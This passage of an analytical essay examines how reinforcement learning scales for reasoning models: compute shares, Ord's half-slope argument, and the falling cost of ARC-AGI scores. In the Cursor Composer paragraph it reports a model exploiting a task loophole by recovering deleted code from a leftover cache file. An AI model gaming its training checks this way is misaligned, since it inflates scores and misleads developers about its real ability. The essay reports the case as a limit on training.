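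R1's numbers show how Epoch AI could arrive at that date. RL compute would have to grow about 170-fold to get from 6 × 10²³ operations to 10²⁶. At tenfold every four months, that takes about nine months, or about eleven if the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year. After that, progress would slow sharply. At 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, tenfold growth every four months adds 48 points a year, while fourfold annual growth adds about 10. No exam score can rise 48 points a year for long, but the slowdown would be similar on a harder test.

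Epoch AI named other possible limits. Suitable problems might run out, and RL might not work as well outside mathematics and coding. Epoch also acknowledged that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to claim publicly that it had reached this point. At the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL compute was as large as pre-training compute. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) called this an industry first. A month earlier, Patel and Kourabi had written that AI companies' spending on RL was generally small, especially compared with pre-training. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that xAI said it had used ten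 times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though this relies on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3. If half of that was RL, the RL cost about $245 million and used almost 900 times as many H100-hours as Nvidia reported for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Ten times as much RL would then cost an extra $2.2 billion. The same tenfold increase for DeepSeek-R1 would have cost an extra $9 million, based on the estimated cost of its RL.

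Equal compute probably meant equal time on the chips rather than an equal number of operations. Chips spend more of their time waiting when a model writes text than when it learns from existing text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their top speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, chips perform half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pre-training. Some commenters on the launch suggested that Grok 4's RL took only about a fifth as many operations as its pre-training.

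xAI's efficiency claims make the figures harder still to interpret. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, the company said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training compute six times as efficient. If xAI included that gain in its tenfold increase over Grok 3, the increase in chip time was less than twofold.

### The share of RL in 2026

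By January 2026, SemiAnalysis had changed its description of the industry. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that AI companies were concentrating on scaling RL compute and that major gains in capability were coming from it. They did not give a figure for RL's share of training.

The clearest figures come from Cursor, which makes software for writing code. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model. Post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, used more compute than pre-training the base model. If post-training was all RL and used only slightly more compute than pre-training, the previous version's RL used about 5% as much compute as pre-training. The twentyfold increase would then have less than doubled total training compute, but another twentyfold increase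 would multiply the total by more than ten.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". RL's share was at most 85%, because Cursor also continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from. These shares are high partly because Cursor built on existing models. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. RL's share could be lower in that model.

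Cursor also ran into one of the limits Epoch AI had described. During RL, Composer began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Some of the new tasks had loopholes. In one, Cursor had removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it, and the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. More compute on such tasks would raise the training score without making the model a better programmer. A shortage of good problems may be one of the constraints that OpenAI said differ from those on pre-training.

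Smaller developers still use very little RL. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an open model trained from scratch, reports that all post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours. That is 1.6% of the chip time but only about 0.6% of the operations, so the share depends heavily on the unit. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the final RL run took 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pre-training.

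Spending a small share of compute on RL can be sensible when the budget is small. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because RL worked better once pre-training had produced a strong enough model. The experiment used models thousands of times smaller than o1, so the percentages may not carry over.

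None of these figures can be projected back to 2024 with much confidence. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that developers had probably made RL much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

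## Does reinforcement learning use compute less efficiently than longer thinking?

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord claims that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking to produce the same gain. He derives this from the two o1 charts and checks it against later models. While RL made up a tiny part of training, developers could scale it up without worrying much about small gains. That changes once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI said it did for Grok 4. Ord also argues that more RL cannot deliver another improvement as large as those between the early GPT models, but this claim is much shakier.

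### Comparing the slopes

On Ord's readings, accuracy rises 30 points per tenfold on the test-time chart and 16.5 on the training chart, which Ord treats as half. Let *s* be the training slope divided by the test-time slope. Multiplying RL compute by *R* then brings the same gain as multiplying thinking by

*T* = *R*^*s*

If *s* is one half, *T* is the square root of *R*, so ten times as much RL has the same effect as about three times as much thinking. Going from 20% to 80% on the AIME would take 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much RL.

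The 10,000-fold figure depends heavily on rounding. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a rise of 60 points takes 60/16.5 = 3.64 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Only an exact half-slope of 15 points gives four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times. In the chart OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, Ord reads a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which falls in between at about 15.5 points each. The table also repeats the calculation in log-odds, which allow for scores flattening near 0% and 100%.

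| Basis of the calculation | Gain per tenfold increase in RL | RL increase needed for 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| o1 training chart, in points | 16.5 points | 4,300× |
| Exactly half the test-time slope | 15 points | 10,000× |
| o1 and o3 chart, in points | 15.5 points | 7,400× |
| o1 training chart, in log-odds | 0.69 | 11,000× |
| o1 and o3 chart, in log-odds | 0.76 | 4,500× |

Measuring accuracy in log-odds strengthens Ord's case on the o1 charts. The training chart runs only from 33% to 66%, the steepest part of an S-curve, while the test-time chart also includes flatter stretches on both sides. Comparing the slopes in percentage points therefore makes RL look slightly more efficient than it is. In log-odds, the training slope is 49% of the test-time slope.

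The exam's small size adds more uncertainty than the choice of scale. If o1 had solved two more of the 30 problems at the top of the training chart, *s* would be 0.66 and the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 1,100 times as much RL compute. If it had solved two fewer, the climb would take about 36,000 times as much. Ord's figure is accurate to within a factor of ten at best. But even the low estimate is ten times the increase that longer thinking needs, so RL uses compute less efficiently on any of these readings.

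These results come from one exam. The curves for longer thinking vary a lot between tasks, and without matching RL curves, outsiders cannot tell whether RL's slope is also half that of longer thinking on other tasks.

### Evidence from token counts

Earlier the same month, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* addressed the question without a training curve. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumes Anthropic built the newer model from the older one. He used Epoch AI's data on each model's benchmark scores and the number of tokens it wrote.

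He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different response lengths and measured how far the older model's score was below it. That gap is the gain from RL at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from letting the reasoning model write more, up to 30 times as much on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
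|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to attribute about half the gain to RL. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off. They acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the older model. Some of the gain they attributed to RL therefore came from longer output.

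Ord's assumption that Anthropic started from the October release probably doesn't weaken his conclusion. If Anthropic started from a better model, his method would count that improvement as part of the RL gain, and the true share for RL would be even smaller. His straight line is least reliable on the practice exam, where the older model scored close to zero. He also tried S-curves there, and the gain from RL at a fixed length was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

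These percentages are a poor measure of how much RL mattered. Without RL, the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. When Brown and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model a hundred times as many attempts without a checker, its accuracy on MATH rose by less than a point. So most of the 28-point gain on MATH needed both the training and the longer answers, but Ord's method attributes all of it to the longer answers. The method is still a sensible way to work out where the costs fall, because a developer pays for RL once and for longer answers on every question.

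The Claude comparison also covers only the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. To estimate the effect of a further tenfold increase in RL, Ord used OpenAI's charts of accuracy against tokens for successive models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This is close to the 3.2-fold reduction that the square-root rule predicts.

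GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. This is weaker evidence, because Ord had no figure for how much RL compute GPT-5 used. He says the reduction would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute, but that inference assumes the rule the comparison is meant to support.

Even the o1–o3 match overstates the gain from RL because, as Ord himself had pointed out, data from released models reflect every other improvement as well as RL. If OpenAI's other changes to o3 accounted for part of the threefold reduction in thinking, ten times as much RL helped less than three times as much thinking, and RL is even less efficient than Ord says.

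The evidence for the rate of improvement from longer thinking is broader. Ord finds that scores rise at about the same rate as in o1's test-time chart, from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in tokens, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the practice AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles. He notes that some models level off early or improve more slowly. The lines for the OpenAI models are roughly parallel, so newer models seem to need fewer tokens to reach a given score but gain no more from each tenfold increase.

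### When the inefficient method is the cheaper one

RL can still use less compute overall while it is a small part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only about 9% to total training compute, and getting the same gain without it would require tripling the reasoning tokens in every answer. He calls this a great deal for a company that deploys its models widely.

The two slopes can be put into one formula to see how long the bargain lasts. Let *R* be the money spent on RL and *I* the money spent answering questions over the model's life. If the straight lines hold, the gains simply add, and the number of questions stays the same, then

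accuracy = *a* + 15·log₁₀(*R*) + 30·log₁₀(*I*)

If a developer spends *R* on RL and *I* on answering questions, an extra dollar on RL brings a gain proportional to 15/*R*, and an extra dollar on longer thinking brings one proportional to 30/*I*. So although RL has half the slope, the next dollar is better spent on RL until RL spending reaches half of what the developer spends on answering questions. Ord says that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, which leaves considerable room to spend more on RL.

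In the online discussion of his essay, Ord suggested that developers should scale thinking by twice as many tenfold increases as RL, for example 10,000-fold for thinking and a hundredfold for RL. RL would then take up an ever-smaller share of compute and supply about 20% of the gains. This doesn't follow from the formula, under which the most efficient split is one part RL to two parts thinking, however much compute is used. Both should therefore grow by the same factor, with RL supplying a third of the gain. The formula assumes that RL and thinking contribute separately, which is doubtful for reasons that also bear on why the training slope is so shallow.

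### From a half-slope to a millionfold

Ord's larger claim is about what he calls a GPT-level jump, an improvement like those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of these took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. To work out how much RL compute would give the same improvement, Ord needs to know how much extra thinking matches a given increase in training, which the o1 charts don't show. He uses a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on board games and a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. By both estimates, using 100 times as much compute in training improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much when the model is run.

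A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases. At half the slope, RL needs six for the same gain, or a millionfold increase. Ord calls the figure an educated guess. The table shows how it changes with the exchange rate and the slope ratio, using the range of ratios that a difference of two AIME problems in either direction would produce.

| Thinking worth 100× of pre-training | RL needed if *s* = 0.44 | RL needed if *s* = 0.5 | RL needed if *s* = 0.66 |
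|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 36,000× | 10,000× | 1,100× |
| 1,000× (Ord's assumption) | 6.8 million× | 1 million× | 35,000× |
| 10,000× | 1.3 billion× | 100 million× | 1.1 million× |

The answers range over six powers of ten, and they depend more on the exchange rate between thinking and pre-training than on the slope. The two estimates behind that exchange rate predate o1. If RL has since taught models to use long chains of thought better, less thinking would match a hundredfold increase in pre-training, and the correct answer would be in a higher row of the table, where less RL is needed.

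Ord illustrates a millionfold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. Scaling up that much would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each and using five years of the whole world's electricity for one training run. He estimates that by late 2025 developers had already increased RL about a millionfold from its starting point while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion, that increase delivered about one GPT-level jump. Another such jump would multiply the total cost of training by a million.

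Ord softened his conclusion slightly between versions. In October, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from another tenfold increase in RL. In the November preprint, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He ended the October essay by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. After a reader objected, Ord agreed that the line came across more strongly than he had intended, and in the preprint he suggests that developers "may be losing" this ability.

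### Why the training slope might be shallow

Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each RL attempt. In pre-training, the text supplies the correct next token at every step. According to his earlier essay, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, each token can carry at most 16 bits of information at the start of pre-training, about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and a few bits once pre-training is well under way. In RL on competition mathematics, the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

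One reader found a mathematical problem with that explanation. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to teach the same amount. Accuracy after RL with compute *C* would then equal accuracy after pre-training with *C*/10,000:

accuracy = *a* + *b*·log₁₀(*C*/10,000) = (*a* − 4*b*) + *b*·log₁₀(*C*)

The line moves down by 4*b*, but its slope is still *b*. A constant inefficiency of any size shifts a line on a log-x chart without changing its slope, so the slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord accepted this and said he had meant to draw a qualitative connection between two large effects.

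The reader suggested ways RL could lose efficiency during training. As the model gets more answers right, each right-or-wrong verdict provides less information. A verdict provides one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.47 bits on average at a 90% success rate. Developers can offset this by giving the model harder problems. The model may also become so specialised in its training problems that what it learns no longer helps on the test. Better and more varied problems would reduce that loss.

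The remaining possibility, longer answers, counts most clearly against RL. Ord had a good example from DeepSeek's paper on R1, in which the average answer lengthened roughly in a straight line, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps of training. Longer answers make each step more expensive. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so that step *n* costs *c*·*n*, the total cost of *n* steps is

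*C* ≈ *c*·*n*²/2

The number of steps therefore grows as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by only *b*/2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. More generally, if length grows as the number of steps to the power *k*, accuracy rises by *b*/(*k* + 1) points for each tenfold increase in compute.

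With R1's numbers, the slope falls slightly less, because R1's answers did not start at zero length. The last hundredfold of compute covers roughly steps 500 to 8,000, which is 16 times as many steps rather than ten. The slope per tenfold of compute would then be about 60% of the slope per tenfold of steps. Either way, growing length could explain much of the gap between RL and a method that uses the same compute at every step. Ord thought it might explain the whole difference he had observed, but he warned that the calculation needed some sizeable assumptions.

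Longer answers also raise accuracy on their own. In the R1 example, answers grow from about 1,000 tokens to 9,000 over the last hundredfold increase in compute. On o1's test-time chart, a ninefold increase in thinking raises accuracy by about 28 points, compared with a 33-point rise across the whole training chart. If o1's answers grew in the same way, longer thinking could explain most of the gain on the training chart, and RL would have added about five points at a fixed answer length.

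This would also halve the slope, because if thinking length grows as the square root of training compute, 30 points for each tenfold increase in length is 15 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The training chart would show the same relationship as the test-time chart, but plotted against training compute, which has to grow a hundredfold for thinking length to grow tenfold.

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without knowing how long o1's answers were during training, but the comparison between o1 and o3 is evidence against it. o3 matches o1's accuracy with a third of the tokens, which amounts to about 14 points more accuracy at equal length. That is far more than we would expect if a hundredfold increase in RL compute added only five points at a fixed length. Either OpenAI's other changes to o3 produced most of the gain, or RL improved o1's accuracy at a fixed length by more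 than the R1 numbers suggest.

The reader who raised the shifting-line problem expected the slope to improve. RL started with so little compute that adding more was at first cheaper for developers than collecting better problems. Once compute becomes the larger expense, they will invest in both, and the slope should move back towards that of pre-training. He guessed that matching a given increase in pre-training compute would take that increase raised to a power of 1.5 to 2 in RL compute, while Ord's figures imply a power of 3. By his guess, matching 100 times the pre-training would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL, rather than a million.

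Cursor needed harder problems while training Composer, which shows that data can hold RL back. Cursor published no curve, however, so its experience doesn't show that better data restores the slope. Developers could also limit how long answers grow during training. The same reader proposed this, though he thought they had little reason to do it while problems were scarcer than compute.

### Whether training raises the ceiling

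Another reader objected that Ord compared RL and thinking on the steep part of the test-time curve, where more thinking is bound to look efficient. The curve eventually levels off, and more training raises the level it reaches. GPT-5 with unlimited thinking is much better than GPT-4 with unlimited thinking, so the reader concluded that the gain from RL can't be expressed as a number of extra thinking tokens.

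He raised the objection by asking about Grok 4, supposing that xAI had given it about 10,000 times as much RL as some earlier version. If 10,000 times as much RL improves performance as much as 100 times as much thinking, the earlier version should match the final one when it thinks 100 times longer. He doubted that it would.

Ord agreed that RL makes longer chains productive and said that most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that a company has to pay for both the training and the longer thinking each time the model is used, so RL does not avoid costs per question that rise 10, 100 or 1,000 times. He said he had examined the matter because two people had disputed his earlier statements. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had said that RL makes models much better at the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI had said that the growth in tokens was a one-off,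 after which further gains would come from RL.

By the end of the exchange, Ord and the reader agreed on the mechanism but not on how much it mattered. The reader expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last one, mostly by making even longer chains of thought useful, and thought customers would pay for the longer tasks this made possible. Ord doubted that most would.

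The objection does show a limit of the square-root rule, which measures how far a curve moves to the left. If o1 levelled off at 85% on some exam and o3 reached 88%, no amount of extra thinking would bring o1 up to o3, and the rule could not measure the difference. The rule works only where both models reach the same scores, and Ord took his threefold savings from those parts of the curves.

How far the ceiling can rise depends partly on what RL does to a model. Sharmake, a commenter on Ord's Effective Altruism Forum essay, suggested that current RL mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in pre-training. The s1 model of Muennighoff and colleagues fits this idea, since it learned to use longer thinking without any RL. If RL only draws out existing abilities, its returns should fade as fewer remain to draw out.

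Another commenter, Peter, thought it more likely that RL teaches new skills. He expected each new kind of training task to produce its own S-curve, so developers could sustain progress by adding tasks. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes a similar curve for individual runs, which rise quickly and then slowly saturate. On either account, the straight line through o1's dots is a poor guide to what happens after a further millionfold increase in compute.

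A third commenter, MattJ, compared the bottleneck to the engineering problems of the Manhattan Project, which were solved with money and effort. He also suspected that companies were hiding improvements in RL from their competitors. Yarrow Bouchard replied that nobody can forecast a breakthrough from an analogy. Bouchard thought the essay's main lesson held whether or not RL kept working, because the world lacks the chips, electricity and capital for another millionfold increase.

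### Replies in 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI called Ord's framing useful but the data on RL scaling thin, and argued that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The thin data most weakens the millionfold figure, which combines an uncertain exchange rate with an uncertain slope. It matters less for his claim that RL could soon no longer be scaled up without adding much to total training compute. That claim follows from RL's share of the total, and would hold with a slope half or twice as steep. Cursor's later figures for its Composer models support it.

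*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that developers will hit a wall if they keep using exactly the same methods, but notes that they have already found a new approach twice and may do so again. It also argues that a wall would not stop progress, because better algorithms make compute about three times as effective each year and better hardware adds a factor of 1.4. Together these give a tenfold increase in effective compute every 1.6 years, even if spending stops growing. The response therefore predicts that immense growth in capabilities will continue.

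Its figures can be combined with Ord's. If RL benefits fully from both kinds of progress, a millionfold increase takes nearly ten years. The more optimistic range of 1,000 to 10,000 times takes about five to six and a half years, and the hundredfold increase in pre-training that used to bring a GPT-level jump takes a little over three. RL would therefore keep improving models without any growth in spending, but by Ord's estimate only about a third as fast as pre-training.

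Ord has since presented RL as an extreme case of a general problem. In his February 2026 discussion thread with Tremlett, he wrote that every kind of compute scaling is inefficient by most standard measures, and that exponential growth in inputs may be hiding basic weaknesses in the learning algorithms. He added that RL helps mainly with abilities whose results a program or person can verify, which excludes many kinds of work. He also acknowledged that some gains were still coming, partly from new compute coming into use, and said that his predictions were more about "appreciable slowing in 2027+" than about 2026.

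## What did higher scores cost, and how fast has the price fallen?

Ord's comparison of RL with longer thinking counts only compute, but a developer pays for RL once and for thinking with every question. OpenAI's charts don't show this difference. Both have the same kind of axis, so a step to the right looks the same on each.

### Paying once or paying every time

Suppose a developer has spent $1 million on RL, and each answer costs 1 cent. By Ord's square-root rule, ten times as much RL gives about the same gain as three times as much thinking. The extra RL costs $9 million once, and the extra thinking costs 2 cents per question. If users ask a million questions, the extra thinking costs $20,000, far less than the RL. If they ask 10 billion, it costs $200 million, and more RL would have been cheaper.

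The table repeats this step four times. Each row assumes that the developer took the earlier steps in the same way.

| Step | Extra cost of RL, paid once | Extra cost of thinking, per question | Number of questions at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $9 million | 2 cents | 450 million |
| Second | $90 million | 6 cents | 1.5 billion |
| Third | $900 million | 18 cents | 5 billion |
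| Fourth | $9 billion | 54 cents | 17 billion |

The break-even number rises because each step multiplies RL costs by ten but thinking costs by only three. A company with many billions of questions to answer may still prefer RL, but a user with one valuable problem would prefer longer thinking, because they can buy it for that problem alone.

The two costs are connected, since RL lengthens a model's answers. A developer can also make thinking a one-off cost by training a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's long chains of thought, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives distillation as one reason the price of a given ability falls.

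### The o3 chart and its dollar axis

The chart of o3's ARC-AGI results, published in December 2024, shows cost per puzzle on a logarithmic axis, with the numbers that the o1 charts lacked. The o3 points come from ARC Prize's test of a preview version on 100 semi-private puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% at the low setting and 87.5% at the high setting, which used 1,024 samples per puzzle.

In his log-x essay for Forethought, Ord put the cost of o3's high setting at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. ARC Prize, which had paid people to solve the puzzles, put the human cost at roughly $5. Even o3's low setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting.

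OpenAI and ARC Prize never tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, so the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model rather than higher spending. Ord tried to separate the two by drawing a line through each model's points. By this method, a given score cost roughly a third as much with the finished o1 as with the pre-release version. o3 also seemed to score better for its cost, but he could not be sure because o1's line would probably have flattened at higher spending. He called the chart weak evidence about the pace of progress.

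The dollar figures were also uncertain. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by an assumed price. It initially put the cost of 400 public puzzles at the low setting at $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize gave no cost for the high setting but said that setting used roughly 172 times the compute, which would come to about $2,900 a puzzle at the same price per token.

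In March 2025, ARC Prize switched its estimates to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which made every estimate ten times higher. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said o1-pro was a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute it used, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025, ARC Prize changed the price again, to that of o3-pro. The first two token prices in the table are calculated from ARC Prize's published costs and token counts.

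| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | possibly $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The test and its token counts did not change. ARC Prize's results table still mixes the estimates. It lists the March figure of $66,772 for the 400 public puzzles at the low setting. At $80 per million tokens, those puzzles would cost about $8,900.

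The March revision made o3 look much less impressive, because it left o3 barely above the o1 trend on the chart. In a thread on 2 April, Ord (2025) said that o3's extra training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining difference. He also noted that people had told him the price would soon come down, but it had gone up tenfold. The December price moved the low setting almost back to its original position on the chart, so the comparison with o1 is again closer to the one in his January essay.

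Whichever price is right, the high setting was very wasteful. Ord calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at that setting, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At the latest price, moving from the low to the high setting added $453,000 to the cost of the 100 puzzles and raised the score by 11.8 points, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

### Ord's forecast and what happened

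Ord used the chart to estimate when such results would become affordable. He assumed that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would together cut costs roughly fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take about five years (log(1,000)/log(4)). He wrote that OpenAI was showing what should be possible at the same cost in 2030.

His own guess was that AI systems would exceed o3's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, or by January 2031. He named several uncertainties, including whether past gains in training efficiency were a good guide to gains in the efficiency of running a model.

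By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had matched the 75% score of o3's low setting at $0.493 per puzzle, about a fiftieth of that setting's latest estimated cost, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that thinks for longer, matched the high setting's 87.5% at a presumed $44 per puzzle. That was about a hundredth of the high setting's cost, but still about 15 times what a person costs.

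Gemini 3.1 Pro then passed both of Ord's thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that it scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, a result ARC Prize verified. The cost is plausible because Google charged the same price per input token as for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Intelligibberish's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown* (20 February 2026). It also fits the $0.96 per puzzle that *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives for the same model on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format.

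Ord correctly forecast that the change would take less than six years. It took at most 13 months from his essay. If costs had fallen fourfold a year, the price would have dropped from $4,560 to about $900 in the 14 months after the o3 test, but it actually fell to 52 cents, with a higher score.

Much of this fall reflects how o3 got its 87.5%. The 8,800-fold drop from $4,560 to $0.52 consists of a factor of 172 between o3's two settings and a further factor of about 50 below the low setting. Between those settings, o3 gained only about 0.4 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. A new model that was 0.8 better in log-odds at the low setting's cost would therefore have matched the high setting with 172 times less compute. Ord had projected steady savings on the same method, but a better model did not need 1,024 samples.

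That leaves a fiftyfold fall in 14 months, still much faster than fourfold a year. Training aimed at this benchmark may explain part of it. OpenAI said it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set. The Decoder reported that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The effect of the training is unknown because ARC Prize never tested an o3 preview without it, and the released version also used much less compute.

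The format was also familiar by 2026. ARC-AGI dates from 2019, and by December 2024 a combination of cheap programs entered in ARC Prize's contest could already score 81% on a private set. If Google trained Gemini on many similar puzzles, part of the fall in price is specific to ARC puzzles and doesn't apply to reasoning in general.

The ARC-AGI-2 results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. But the two ARC-AGI benchmarks share a format, so training on one kind of puzzle may help with the other. Estimating the price of a typical task therefore requires broader evidence.

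### A fixed score gets cheaper while the best score gets dearer

METR (2026) distinguishes two measures on a curve of score against spending. One is the score a model reaches at a high level of spending, roughly where its curve levels off. The other is the least spending the model needs to reach a chosen score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. The two measures can give opposite impressions of the trend over time.

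Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends in the same data. They combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens models used on benchmarks with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They priced whole benchmark runs, so their figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They looked mainly at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these, the cost of a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about 11.7-fold on a practice AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the software test, was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that the price could have risen instead.

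Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The researchers explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but one more point on a benchmark takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Their estimate of the yearly rise is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

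The study also estimated progress with spending held constant. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain in log-odds fell from 1.30 to 0.68 after controlling for cost, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On the practice AIME, the kind of exam in OpenAI's charts, it fell only from 2.6 to 2.2, so most of the progress in this period did not depend on paying more. A model that cost $0.10 to run on that exam scored about the same as a $1.00 model had three months earlier.

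In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI gave an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold, a rate of about fivefold per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of having AI do a given task generally falls five- to tenfold each year. In its example, recreating a complex web interface for an economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years.

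Ord says that each further gain from thinking multiplies the cost of every use, not that any particular task stays expensive. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, which users pay for each time. But it objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when released, so his analysis missed how quickly cheaper ones catch up. Bills can therefore rise for people who always want the newest ability, even as last year's ability gets cheaper.

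In a talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier called this an "important tension" because it makes dangerous or useful abilities harder to test for before they become cheap. An evaluation limited to inexpensive runs may miss what a model can do with a larger budget. The ARC Prize leaderboard, for example, leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

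Epoch AI also doubts that prices can keep falling at this rate. Models below a certain size may be too small for general work however developers train them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may fall faster than the price of useful work. Epoch AI's later piece, *Is a compute crunch coming*, argued that a compute shortage was likely if current trends continued. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, although Epoch AI expected the smaller models to match today's best quickly.

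### Larger tasks and the cost of a person

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to a different part of the argument. He points out that a bill can rise because a model uses more compute on the same task or because it does larger tasks. A person also costs more for a day's work than for an hour's, so he measures the cost of using an AI as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

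Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 where a person would charge $50, and a later model does an eight-hour job for $40 where a person would charge $400. Spending per job has risen eightfold, but the model still costs a tenth as much as a person. Greenblatt doesn't call this inference scaling, and this kind of progress could continue without making AI less competitive. If the later model instead needed $50 for the one-hour job, it would cost as much as a person, and any further gains from spending more on that job would make it more expensive than a person.

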